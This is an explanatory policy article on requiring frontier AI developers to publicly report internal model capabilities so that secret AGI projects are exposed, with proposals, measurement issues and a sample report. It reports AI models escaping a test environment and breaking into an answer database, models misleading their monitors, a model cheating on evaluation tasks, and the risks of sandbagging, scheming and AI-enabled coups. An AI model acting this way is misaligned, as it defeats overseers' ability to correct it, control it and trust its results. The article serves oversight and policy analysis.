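# Public capability reporting by frontier AI developers as a safeguard against secret AGI projects

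## Secret AGI projects and the proposal for public reporting

Public capability reporting is a proposed rule that would require the companies building the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) to tell the public what their most capable systems can do, including systems they have not released. Some researchers favour the rule as a safeguard against a company or government building artificial general intelligence (AGI) while almost nobody outside knows about it.

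Definitions of AGI vary. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now directs a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, defines it as a system at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task. Because AI research is a cognitive task, such a system could do the work of the people who built it.

A *frontier developer* is a company that trains AI models that are among the most capable, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. A reporting rule would bind only some of these companies, called its *covered developers*, and each law sets its own threshold for coverage. A *capability report* is the statement that covered developers publish. A report's *trigger* is the event or date that makes it due, such as a test score or the end of a quarter.

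Companies use their models before they sell them, and they never sell some of them. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the safety organisation Apollo Research, defines *internal deployment* as making a system available exclusively to the organisation that developed it. Such a system may run without the safeguards of the public version, and staff may let it read the company's code or use its computing clusters. Problems with an internal model can still affect outsiders. According to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*, OpenAI announced in July 2026 that a guardrail-free version of one model and a more capable unreleased model had escaped a test environment. They then broke into a database containing the test answers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI tools.

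*AI research automation*, the use of AI systems to build better ones, has begun. According to Transformer, Anthropic disclosed in June 2026 that its model Claude writes over 80% of the company's internal code, and OpenAI increased the share of computing power it devotes to writing internal AI code a hundredfold in six months. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues judged in August 2026 that the evidence points to rapid movement towards full automation, but that its effect on the pace of AI capabilities is less clear. They still recommended giving the government and the public more visibility into it.

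A *secret AGI project* develops AGI, or systems close to it, whose capabilities only a small group inside a company or a government knows about. Most regulation would not reveal such a project, because developers' obligations apply mainly when they release a system to others, according to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026).

### Kokotajlo's case against secrecy

Kokotajlo published his argument in April 2025, in the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*. He thinks there is a good chance of AGI before the end of the decade. By default, he writes, its existence would stay secret for some months, because only a few teams, the leadership and the security staff would know what the newest systems could do. He guessed that developers then usually announced a capability about three to nine months after it first existed, a delay called the *disclosure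 lag*. He expects the leaders of an AGI project to deliberately lengthen this lag while they use the system to automate their research and build stronger systems.

He gives several reasons why developers might keep AGI secret. They would fear a public backlash and that competitors would race harder to catch up, and privately they might also fear being shut down. His precedent is the Manhattan Project, whose leaders hid it from Congress partly because they thought Congress might cut off the money. Stix and colleagues add a commercial reason. AI researchers are a frontier developer's scarcest and most expensive labour. A company whose best system could expand its research staff from hundreds to the equivalent of tens of millions might gain far more by using the system than by selling it. Selling it would also give its rivals the same advantage.

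Large projects are hard to keep secret because they usually need many staff, who may talk. Kokotajlo thinks AGI weakens this check because research done by AI systems needs fewer people than Dragonfly and Maven, two projects that Google tried to keep quiet. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a study of how a small group could use AI to seize power, goes further and argues that once AI systems do all of the research and development, a handful of executives could produce successive generations of models without involving anyone else.

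Kokotajlo argues that even leaders with bad intentions would want to tell the President about a secret AGI project. If they kept it from him and an employee then raised the alarm, he might shut it down. If they had already briefed him and asked for his help in keeping the technology out of Chinese hands, he would see the same employee as a traitor. The President would also lack the expertise to judge the company's safety claims, and he would hesitate to consult outside experts because any of them could leak the secret.

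Kokotajlo sees two dangers in this. The first is loss of control. An AI system is *aligned* if it has the goals and constraints its developers intended. Developers can fix an ordinary alignment failure once it shows, but some failures lead the system to stop people from noticing and fixing them. A single failure of this second kind could be catastrophic if the system is more capable than its overseers and has wide permissions, and Kokotajlo expects hurried, automated development to produce at least a few. Stix and colleagues call such a system *scheming* and worry that it could gather access and resources while doing the company's research.

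Secrecy makes this worse by reducing the number of people who check the systems. Kokotajlo imagines a few dozen people checking whether the systems are trustworthy, and a similarly small group of executives and officials deciding which of their warnings to believe. That group would face hard questions, such as whom the system should obey if the government and the company's leaders disagree, and whether the company should pay for a redesign that would let it monitor the system's thoughts if the result would be late, expensive and less powerful. He predicts that the most likely outcome is a misaligned superhuman system that the people in charge believe is aligned.

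That is a forecast that no experiment could have tested. Some later reporting makes the self-concealing failure look less hypothetical. In November 2026, IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too* relayed an Axios report, based on more than two dozen sources, that some internal models at Anthropic and OpenAI had concealed how they reached their answers or had given misleading explanations to satisfy human monitors. The sources were anonymous, and outsiders cannot repeat the tests they described.

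The second danger remains even if alignment succeeds. A tiny group would then control systems that do what it wants, and could use them to take over the government. Kokotajlo also describes a less dramatic path, in which leaders fear being put on trial for earlier reckless decisions if they give up power, and so ask their AIs how to avoid that. Forethought treats exclusive access to superhuman skill in weapons design, strategy, persuasion or hacking as one of three factors that raise the risk of a coup, even in an established democracy. It also points out that executives might hide how good their systems are, and that at the time of writing no rule required companies to publicly disclose what their internal models could do. Once progress accelerates, a lead of a few months could be enormous.

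### Whether anyone would want a secret project

Secrecy costs an AI developer money, because developers earn revenue by offering customers their best models, and investors like visible growth. If this commercial pressure holds, no company would keep its strongest system to itself for long.

Stix and colleagues reply that the pressure depends on the present business model, in which companies sell access to models, and that income from sales may come to seem small compared with what a company could gain by automating its own research. They point to Safe Superintelligence, which says its only goal and product is a safe superintelligence. Anything it builds before then, perhaps including AGI, would probably stay inside the company. A company that wants to keep its customers could sell a weaker model and use the stronger one itself.

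By late 2026, there was some evidence that the need for revenue does not force AI developers to release models promptly. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*, relaying Axios, described the unreleased models at OpenAI and Anthropic as far more capable than the public ones, and mentioned a plan to offer advanced systems only through enterprise, scientific and mathematical applications. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, confirmed part of the Axios reporting. According to the Axios article that appeared as Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), he wrote that the company had pushed back its release schedule and delayed the start of training on its next model by six weeks. These companies have therefore shown that they will forgo income, which is one condition for a secret project. But Amodei disclosed the delays publicly and presented them as a sign of caution, so they are not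 evidence that the companies want to hide what they have.

A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* raised a different doubt, arguing that AI progress is close to predictable and that everyone knows the next problems are longer tasks, better memory and fewer hallucinations. Outsiders can therefore guess what a developer three to nine months ahead has achieved. Another commenter granted that investors and people in the industry probably know roughly what is happening, but thought that without a credible source everyone else could dismiss it as hype. The reply seems right. Outsiders also can't use a trend to confirm that a particular company has reached a capability, only to estimate what to expect and roughly when. Those estimates are least reliable in the case Kokotajlo fears, where automated research makes progress inside one company faster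 than the public record would suggest.

Kokotajlo says leaders will hide AGI partly so that competitors do not race harder, yet he also believes that competitors will race about as hard as they can whatever they hear. These views are compatible only if leaders are mistaken about their rivals, or if their other fears are enough to make them keep AGI secret. He also concedes that some ways of training AGI would be hard to conceal, for instance if the system had to learn from millions of customer interactions.

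### The proposals of 2024 and 2025

Kokotajlo used to think that openness about AGI was bad for humanity because it would start a race, and whoever cut corners on safety or used AGI most aggressively would win. His 2025 post gives three reasons for changing his mind. First, the race is happening anyway, and China's government will find out what American companies are doing whether or not the American public does, just as the Soviet Union found out about the Manhattan Project while Congress did not. Second, he had thought of openness as a choice between publishing a model's *weights*, the numbers that make it run, and telling people nothing, and had overlooked the options in between. Third, he had underestimated the problem of concentrated power and assumed it would be enough for good people to reach AGI first.

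The first proposal came before that post. In October 2024, weeks after California's governor vetoed an AI safety bill called SB 1047, Kokotajlo and the policy analyst Dean Ball published the Foundation for American Innovation's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024). They had disagreed about the bill. They agreed that a company could build a world-changing system more or less in secret, and proposed four measures, each of which could be a law or a voluntary commitment:

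- **Capabilities in development.** When a developer first observes that a system has reached a novel and major capability, as measured by the developer's own safety plan, it informs the public. It discloses the fact that it attained the capability and keeps the method to itself. The federal AI Safety Institute could pass on the news, in which case the developer could remain anonymous.
- **Training goals.** Developers publish the document that describes how they want their models to behave, as Anthropic does with its constitution and OpenAI with its model spec.
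- **Safety cases.** Developers publish their explanation of how their models will pursue the intended goals, or at least of why the models will not cause a catastrophe. They may redact sensitive parts, and no regulator has to approve the document.
- **Whistleblower protections.** Employees who report violations of the law or extreme risks receive protection, with the final text of SB 1047 as the starting point.

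Both men could accept the proposal because its first measure would have developers disclose that they had reached a capability, but not how. In The Cognitive Revolution's interview *AGI Lab Transparency Requirements & Whistleblower Protections*, Ball said he did not want to turn the companies' intellectual property into common property, since it matters for national security and for their incentive to invest. He gave Anthropic's safety levels as an example of a trigger: if the company became convinced that a model had moved from its level 2 to its level 3, the public would hear of it. Every developer would first have to publish a plan with such levels. Each would therefore choose its own thresholds, and a capability missing from its plan would not trigger a report. Anonymous reporting would also tell people that somebody had reached a dangerous capability without telling them who held it,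 which is much of what they would need to know if they were worried about power.

Ball and Kokotajlo expected different things from the same measures. Ball, who later advised the White House on AI according to Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI*, told The Cognitive Revolution that he favoured largely informal self-governance for the next few years, with better information improving everyone's incentives. He said that a scheme without government audits relies on protected whistleblowers for enforcement. Kokotajlo wanted regulation that would move decisions out of the companies' hands, and saw transparency as a foundation for it. They also understood "safety case" differently. Ball meant an argument that a particular model complies with the company's general safety plan, while Kokotajlo meant any document explaining why the feared outcomes will not happen. Kokotajlo would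 have accepted a paragraph saying that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, was too weak to cause them, with longer documents as models became more capable.

Kokotajlo's package of 2025 goes a good deal further. He first wants chief executives to state publicly that training AGI in secret, if it turns out to be possible, would be unsafe and unethical, and to promise not to do it. Then he wants voluntary commitments, regulations or executive orders with public reporting requirements. He offers these examples:

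- Once a developer's systems reach a set score on chosen benchmarks, it posts a public leaderboard showing its best internal results on every capability measure of interest.
- It gives at least ten thousand outside researchers access to all the models it is still using internally, under heavy monitoring, so that they can search for flaws and work on alignment.
- It publishes a safety case, keeps it up to date and invites public comment. Its employees may post their own views of the document, critical ones included, without clearing them first.

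He also endorses the measures he had written with Ball. According to the AI Futures Project post, their purpose is to make it impossible to train AGI in secret "without violating these commitments". A company could still keep the secret under such a rule, but only by breaking a promise or a law.

Kokotajlo expects three benefits: ten to a thousand times more brainpower spent on the safety cases and the models, a wider range of voices in the debate that informs decisions, and a smaller chance that a tiny group uses AGI to gain power over everyone else. He accepts that bad actors would learn some things sooner, and commenters worried that the measures would speed up rival American companies. No single measure delivers all three benefits. Citizens and legislators can learn from a leaderboard that a system exists and how capable it is, which bears on the concentration of power. But a leaderboard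 does little to help researchers find a misaligned model, because they need the model itself, or at least the safety case. A rule that required only capability reports would therefore address Kokotajlo's concern about concentrated power much more than his concern about safety.

Others who share his worries differ on what should be disclosed and to whom. Forethought wants developers to share information about capabilities, intended behaviour and the use of computing power. Stix and colleagues recommend "targeted transparency", in which a company gives details of internal systems to selected readers such as cleared staff and government agencies. Kokotajlo has since moved towards more openness. The *ai 2040 transparency plan*, part of a policy roadmap that he and many co-authors published in July 2026, favours "total research transparency", under which the public could immediately see almost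 all algorithmic secrets, experiments and training runs. This abandons the distinction between capability and method on which he and Ball had agreed. One argument for doing so, also made in *total research transparency would be nice*, is that outsiders who can see how a company trained its model are much better placed to notice a hidden loyalty to the company's leaders, which a list of test scores would not reveal.

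In the most sceptical response to the 2025 post *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, a commenter accepted the danger but argued that publicity would not remove it. The commenter argued that whoever chooses a superhuman AI's goals holds the power, and by default that is the developer's leadership. If the leaders informed the President, the power would pass to him. If they went public and tried to set up a democratic process, either the government would take over the process or the result would be close to random, since nobody has a faithful way of combining the preferences of a whole population. Another commenter hoped that a laboratory on the verge of success would keep the executive branch out for the last week or two, so that better people would make the final choices.

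Kokotajlo's claims for his package are modest, so much of this objection doesn't refute them. He writes that the same small and biased group will still make the decisions, but that a seizure of power becomes less likely because the rest of society knows more. That knowledge helps only if some institution can act on it. Congress could hold hearings or pass a law, and a court could hear a case, but only if they find out while they still have leverage over the people who run the project. The sceptic's objection is therefore strong for the last stage of a project, when a few people hold overwhelming capabilities, but weaker for the months or years before it.

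### Three kinds of secret project

A reporting rule faces a different problem depending on who keeps the secret, and from whom.

A covered developer could leave its strongest model out of its reports, even if everything in them is true. The reporting rule would still apply to that model, so the safeguard depends on whether an employee, an auditor or somebody else would discover the omission. The people who write the report may be honest, because leaders could hide a system from most of their own staff. Forethought also raises the possibility that a model secretly loyal to a person or group could underperform in tests on their instructions, leading honest evaluators to record a false score.

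**A developer and the executive branch keep the secret together.** Kokotajlo expects this arrangement by default. Even if the law exists, the officials who would enforce it are parties to the secret. A milder form of shared knowledge already exists. An executive order of June 2026 asked developers to give the federal government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that the testing framework was confidential, and that neither the government nor the companies had to publish results or say who took part. Semafor's *View* explained some of this privacy by noting that early knowledge of a model's hacking abilities has strategic value for offence and defence. The framework shows that officials can learn what an unreleased model can do while the public learns nothing, though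 it is not evidence of a hidden AGI project. Reports that went only to government agencies would leave the public in the same position.

**A secret project may fall outside the reporting rule.** A government might train AGI in its own programme, a foreign company might do it beyond the reach of the law, or a domestic company might stay below the threshold for coverage. None of them would be breaking the rule, so a whistleblower would have no omission to report. The promises Kokotajlo seeks from chief executives would not bind a state laboratory either. His later work tries to extend disclosure by agreement. According to Lawfare, *AI 2040* has the United States and China both adopt far-reaching transparency about their AI research to prevent a race between them.

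## What a capability report would contain

A law based on Kokotajlo's leaderboard would have to specify what developers must report. The candidates are benchmark scores, time horizons, the danger thresholds that companies set for themselves, measures of AI research automation, the *compute* (computing power) that a developer uses, and direct access to the model. The public would learn something about a system near AGI from each of these, but a developer could report most of them honestly and still leave people with a poor idea of how capable its systems are.

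### Benchmark scores

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of problems with a scoring rule. Scores take little effort to produce, and publishing them reveals little about how a company built its model. They are most useful when a company reports them regularly over time and includes its unreleased models.

Anthropic's figures show how much unreleased models matter. The company combines its benchmark results into a single number, its own version of an index from the research group Epoch AI. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, examined Anthropic's internal data between August and October 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that this number had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had published a figure of 1.7 with its Haiku 5.5 model. Infobae's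 *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) attributes METR's higher figure to the inclusion of new models that Anthropic had not released. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi argues that the internal scores rule out the possibility that Mythos, one of the public models, was a single jump and that the pace had otherwise stayed the same. He says someone who saw only the public models could still make that case.

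A low score, if the testing was good, is stronger evidence about AGI than a high one. An AGI should match the best humans on any fair test, so a developer whose best model fails a test that experts pass does not have AGI. A high score doesn't prove that a developer has AGI, because benchmarks favour problems with answers that are easy to check. METR gave this as a reason why Anthropic's index might exaggerate real improvement. In November 2026 Epoch AI tried six models, including GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2, on real tasks from its own work. According to *Our latest work*, none of them met the standard Epoch AI sets for employees, not even the two models at the top of its index.

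### Time horizons

A *time horizon* measures a model's ability by how long the tasks it can do take people, which a legislator can picture more easily than a test score. METR hired programmers and timed them on each task, as Understanding AI describes. One task, speeding up a program for testing financial trades, took them about eight hours. METR then runs a model on the same tasks and estimates the task length at which it succeeds half the time. By this measure, OpenAI's GPT-2 could do tasks that take people about two seconds, and GPT-5 could do tasks that take them around three hours.

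The choice of success rate makes a large difference. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, that model's horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes at a 50% success rate and only 27 minutes at 80%. METR fits a logistic curve to its results, which in simplified form is:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the 50% horizon, and k sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The two figures for Opus 4.5 imply that k is about 0.58, so doubling a task's length raised the odds of failure by only about half. When the curve is this flat, small changes in how many runs count as successes change the horizon a lot. Doubling the odds of success at every length would more than triple it.

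The public could take a rising horizon as a warning that a company was approaching systems able to sustain a research project for weeks, but could not learn from it whether those systems could choose a good project. The Institute for Progress (IFP), the think tank that published Fist and colleagues' recommendations, separates software engineering from *research taste*, the ability to decide which experiments are worth trying. It finds signs of fast improvement in both, but considers the evidence on research taste less clear.

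### Danger thresholds

By December 2025, twelve companies had published policies on severe risks from their models. Nine of the policies set *capability thresholds*, levels of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). OpenAI has two thresholds, *High* and *Critical*. A model reaches High if it significantly increases existing routes to severe harm, and Critical if it presents a meaningful risk of an unprecedented route. For biological and chemical weapons, a model reaches High if it gives a person with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat. It reaches Critical if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it could carry out the whole engineering process without human intervention once connected to the right equipment.

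Ball and Kokotajlo wanted to use thresholds like these as triggers. The thresholds would also work well in a report, because a citizen who doesn't know what 60% on a benchmark means can understand that a model could help a novice make a weapon. The evidence behind such a statement varies. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a guide from an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, describes three common methods. A developer can show that a new model scores below one it already considers safe. It can test for a single skill that experts regard as a bottleneck, such as laboratory technique. Or it can have novices attempt a simulated version of the dangerous task, some with the model and some without, and compare how often they succeed. A statement that a model is "below High" could rest on any of these, so the report should name the method.

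Most thresholds concern weapons and hacking, and a system could be good at both while still being far from AGI. The threshold for automated AI research is more relevant, but not every company has one. In METR's comparison, the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Microsoft and Amazon covered AI research, but Meta's covered only cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks. If a reporting rule had relied on each company's own thresholds, Meta could have automated its entire research department without having to report it. The law would need to set a common list of domains, including AI research.

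### Measures of AI research automation

Chan, Padarath and colleagues argue in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) that benchmarks may not reflect how much companies have automated AI research in practice, or whether human oversight is keeping up. They propose that companies track, among other things, how researchers spend their time, how often AI systems subvert the research process, and the *capital share* of research spending, which is the part spent on equipment and computing instead of wages. The capital share would rise as AI systems took over work from people.

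Anthropic began publishing measurements of this kind in September 2026. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much AI research AI systems perform, how well people oversee them, and how the company allocates its compute. For the first, Anthropic uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL3 an AI collaborates under close human direction, and at AL4 it "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led under 1% of Anthropic's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26% in August. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

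Anthropic made these measurements itself from internal work records, including Slack messages. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledged that the industry has no standard method for such measurements and that using AI systems to judge AI-generated work carries risks. Anthropic plans to have outside evaluators monitor the figures.

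The automation share is the candidate measure most relevant to Kokotajlo's scenario of secret, automated research. If a company sold a mediocre model but reported that AI led 80% of its research, readers would suspect that it was using a better, unreleased one. Regular counts of the AI agents at work would also be informative, because they would show whether a company was heading toward the research staff equivalent to tens of millions that Stix and colleagues imagined. In August, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents running at once on its most-used internal platform.

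The automation share does not measure how much faster research is going. If the shares measured working time, the 26% of work Claude led now took no time, and everything else went at its old pace, research would speed up by a factor of 1/0.74, or about 1.35. METR's estimate for Anthropic was about 2, with anything from 1.3 to 3 plausible. The extra speed may come from the much larger body of work in which AI only assists. Anthropic staff told METR that AI accelerated their research mainly by assisting.

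Surveys of staff are a poor substitute. In informal Slack polls, users of Anthropic's best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because respondents put little effort into their answers and an individual's gain is not the same as the company's. Even an accurate productivity figure would leave its effect on progress open to dispute. Anthropic had estimated that doubling overall progress would take roughly ten times the productivity gain it observed, whereas Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimates that speeding up researchers' labour about fivefold would probably be enough to double it.

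Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 argued that its Opus 4.6 model could not easily automate the jobs of entry-level researchers. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that the company had relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff, because the model had already passed most of its tests of autonomy. In May METR (2026) judged that the risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, and criticised the survey's size, framing and coarse questions. A company that reports survey results should therefore publish the questions and the number of people who answered.

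### Compute and direct access

A report on compute alone could miss faster progress, although compute seems attractive to report because it is physical and hard to exaggerate. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused Anthropic's acceleration, so an observer who tracked only the size of training runs would have missed a doubling in the pace of progress.

How a company divides its compute may reveal more than the total. A company that moved chips from serving customers to running its own experiments would fit Stix and colleagues' prediction that developers will use their best systems themselves instead of selling them. So far Anthropic has published a small part of this breakdown. In the week of 13 to 20 July 2026, about 6% of its compute for AI research and development went to safety work. Within the AI-driven part of that research, the share was about 12%.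 Anthropic called these estimates conservative and noted that compute is an imperfect measure of investment in safety, because some safety research depends more on people than on computing. The figures cover a single week, and a rule would need to require figures for the whole period between reports.

Direct access would let outsiders test for things a developer had overlooked or chosen not to measure, such as hidden loyalties. But even the thousands of researchers whom Kokotajlo wants to admit would have far fewer resources than the company. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, quoted by thezvi, estimated that companies use something like 10,000 times as much compute to run their AIs as outsiders do. The figure was offhand, but if it is roughly right, a company could get results from a model that outsiders with access to the same model could not reproduce. Outsiders could also test only the models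 that the company gave them.

### What the Institute for Progress would have companies publish

IFP sorts the information it wants into five categories. It built on work by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. CSET's workshop report *When AI Builds AI* describes automated AI research as a potential source of major strategic surprise. The table lists the five categories alongside examples of what Anthropic and OpenAI have made public.

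| Category | What IFP asks for | What is already public |
|---|---|---|
| General capabilities and the science of AI | Internal models' results on long and messy tasks; how results improve with resources; which factors drive progress | METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace, including unreleased models, with most of the evidence on causes removed |
| Capabilities for AI research | Tests of coding, of designing and running experiments, and of managing research | Anthropic's results on research tasks, including one project where its models improved performance by 97% and two human researchers by 23% |
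| Each company's automation of its research | Staff numbers, tasks delegated to AI, human review, the gap between public and internal models, and the division of compute | Anthropic's 26% figure, agent counts and safety compute; OpenAI's figure for the growing share of its compute that goes to writing internal AI code |
| Risk management and incidents | Safety frameworks, what companies do to follow them, and incidents that arise from automation | Both companies' frameworks; OpenAI's account of its models' break-in at Hugging Face |
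| Model behaviour specifications | The values and rules that a company trains its models to follow | Anthropic's constitution for Claude; OpenAI's Model Spec |

The companies supplied almost everything in the right-hand column, and they chose what to measure and when to publish it. METR's estimate is a partial exception because METR reached its own conclusions, but it worked from Anthropic's data and reported that the company had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), writing that the causes of the speed-up were commercially sensitive and could give others a roadmap for going faster.

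The public version of METR's report roughly follows the line that Ball and Kokotajlo drew between capabilities and methods. It includes the pace of progress and even the code names of three unreleased models, along with the months in which Anthropic finished training them. A company can evidently publish that much without giving away its methods, but withholding the methods makes it harder for outsiders to judge what will happen next. For example, METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop progress over the following twelve months, but it had little confidence in this conclusion, and Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it.

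IFP wants companies to publish the first three categories voluntarily and opposes a legal mandate for them. It wants Congress to require disclosure only about risk management, incidents and behaviour specifications. For exposing a secret AGI project, these requirements should be reversed, because a company that wanted to hide its best system could publish its safety framework and behaviour specification without disclosing what the system could do. IFP's concern is broader than secret projects, and voluntary publication by several companies would still improve public understanding of the general trend.

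Companies could probably report more than they do now. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* audited what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind publish about their models' written reasoning, the *chain of thought*. It checked for four indicators that developers could reasonably disclose. No company had reported all four, but each had been reported by at least one. A rule could start by requiring every covered developer to publish what some developer has already published.

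### How honest reports can differ

In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, the foundation's set of interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. The scores differed because of the *harness*, the software around a model that passes it the problem, manages its memory and carries out its actions. The model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, which the foundation uses to compare models from different companies, and 99.9% with a harness that had memory-management features designed by OpenAI.

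OpenAI could have reported either number honestly. A reader who saw only the first would think Astra fell well short of people on these puzzles, while one who saw only the second would think it had caught up. A report should include both scores. The standard harness gives a fairer comparison between companies, but the higher score matters more for detecting a secret AGI project, because a company will use its model internally with the best harness it has.

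METR had a different problem in June 2026 with another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated on some of its tasks. METR's estimate of the model's 50% time horizon was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored the cheating. Suppose, for example, that a model attempts ten tasks of the same length, succeeds honestly at four, cheats on three and fails three. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 57% if the tester discards the cheated runs, and 70% if cheating counts as success. Tasks of that length are beyond the model's 50% horizon under the first method and within it under the other two. Because the curve is so flat, the resulting horizons can differ greatly.

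None of the three methods is clearly correct. A model that cheated might have been able to do the task honestly, so counting every cheat as a failure may understate its ability. Counting cheats as successes credits it with work it didn't do. METR had also warned in May that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so the two larger figures are weak evidence that the model could do work of that length. A sensible rule would require the developer to report the strictest figure as the headline, along with the share of runs in which the model cheated and the results under the other methods.

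These cases show most of what a reporting rule has to specify. It must name the test set and require the developer to confirm that the problems were not in the model's training data. It must require results from both a specified common harness and the developer's own. Its scoring rules must cover how to count cheating and, for time horizons, which success rate to use.

The rule must also fix how much computing and how many attempts the model gets for each problem. If attempts are independent, a model that solves a problem 30% of the time in one attempt has about an 83% chance of solving it at least once in five. Without a fixed number, a company could choose the number of attempts that suited it, using fewer to look cautious or more to impress investors.

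The last item is *elicitation*, which means drawing out a model's best performance through better prompts, tools or extra training. A legislator can't fully specify this in advance, because the best techniques change with each model. The rule could instead require a level of effort, such as the effort the developer puts into preparing the model for its own most important uses. It could also require a description of what the testers did.

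### When tests stop working

A benchmark becomes *saturated* when the best models score so highly that it no longer separates them. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that tests their designers had expected to remain difficult for years were becoming saturated within months. If a law named particular benchmarks, companies might soon report 98% on all of them, and the public could not see further progress. The usual remedy is to make harder versions or find new tasks, so a law could let a designated body replace tests without a new legislative vote. Reports could also rely more on measures with no maximum score, such as the pace of progress, although these also need tasks that are difficult enough.

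A second problem is that a model that recognises it is being tested might behave better than it would in ordinary use, or deliberately score badly, which researchers call *sandbagging*. The Frontier Model Forum advises developers to check whether a low score reflects sandbagging or a refusal to answer, to repeat tests with varied prompts, and to compare the results of different kinds of assessment. Developers can also compare test results with the model's everyday work inside the company. If it does badly on tests of research skill while staff hand it more and more of their research, the scores are probably too low.

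Testers can also check the chain of thought for signs that the model has identified the task as a possible test. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* proposes indicators of reasoning quality, including faithfulness, and of how effective monitoring is. These would help outsiders judge how far to trust this method. If the Axios report of internal models misleading their monitors is right, the method is already less reliable than it looks.

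A company may also test too little. If a report is due only when a model crosses a threshold, the company can avoid reporting without lying, by never testing hard enough to find that the model has crossed it. Only seven of the twelve safety policies in METR's comparison addressed eliciting a model's full capabilities. Those of Magic, Naver, Cohere, xAI and NVIDIA did not.

The best remedy is to require some reports on fixed dates, whatever the scores, so that weak testing does not remove the duty to report. The law could also presume that a model has crossed a threshold until the developer shows that it has not. For weaker models this need not take much work, since the developer can show that the new model scores below one already known to be under the threshold. The Frontier Model Forum recommends an appropriate separation between a model's assessors and its developers, which would help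 prevent both careless testing and testing that favors the result the developer wants. Independent testers could then repeat some of the tests.

A report can be accurate and complete without leading anyone to act on it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) raises the question of what value of an automation metric would indicate too much risk. Anthropic has published its automation figures without proposing a level that would trigger limits. A reporting rule can reveal that a system exists without such a level, but Congress or a regulator would need one to decide when to intervene.

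### A sample report

The following one-page report is about an invented company, Example Labs, and its unreleased model, Model K. The company's best public model is Model J.

| Field | Entry | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Model and status | Model K. Training ended on 2 March. About 900 staff use it for research and engineering. No release planned. | Tells the public that the system exists and that the company is using it |
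| Benchmark | 400 unpublished research and coding problems, one attempt each, $50 of computing per problem. Standard harness: 58% (Model J: 44%). Own harness: 81% (Model J: 60%). | Allows comparison between companies, and shows the gap between the internal and public models |
| Time horizon | 40 hours at 50% success and 5 hours at 80%, with cheating counted as failure. The model cheated in 14% of runs on the longest tasks. With cheating counted as success, the 50% figure is 95 hours. Longest task: 160 hours. | Shows what length of work the model can do, how reliably, and how far the answer depends on scoring |
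| Danger thresholds | Biological and chemical: High. Cyber: High. AI research: High, and testers could not rule out Critical. Method: simulated tasks in all three domains. | Names the abilities that could harm outsiders, and admits uncertainty |
| Research automation | AI leads 41% of AI research work and collaborates on 50%. None is fully autonomous. Model J rated 2,000 work records. Staff checked 200 and agreed with 83% of the ratings. | Shows how far the company has handed its research to AI, and who made the measurement |
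| Pace | Benchmark index growing at 2.2 times the previous year's rate (95% interval 1.6 to 3.0), counting unreleased models. | Reveals an acceleration that public models might not show |
| Compute shares this quarter | Customers 38%, training 27%, experiments designed by AI 21%, experiments designed by people 14%. | Shows whether the company is shifting from selling AI to using it |
| Testing effort | 24 staff for five weeks, with safeguards off and extra training on similar tasks. The model mentioned a possible test in 9% of transcripts. | Lets readers judge whether the scores understate the model |
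| Other systems | No other system scores higher on any measure above. One larger model is in training and has had no tests. | Commits the company to a claim about what it has left out |

Model K is not AGI by Kokotajlo's definition. It fails 19% of the benchmark problems even with the company's own harness, and presumably the best human experts could solve some of those. But the report would still give Congress reason to pay attention, because it shows that Example Labs has a model well ahead of anything it sells, has no plan to release it, and cannot rule out that the model has reached the highest threshold for AI research. The benchmark scores alone would not show most of this.

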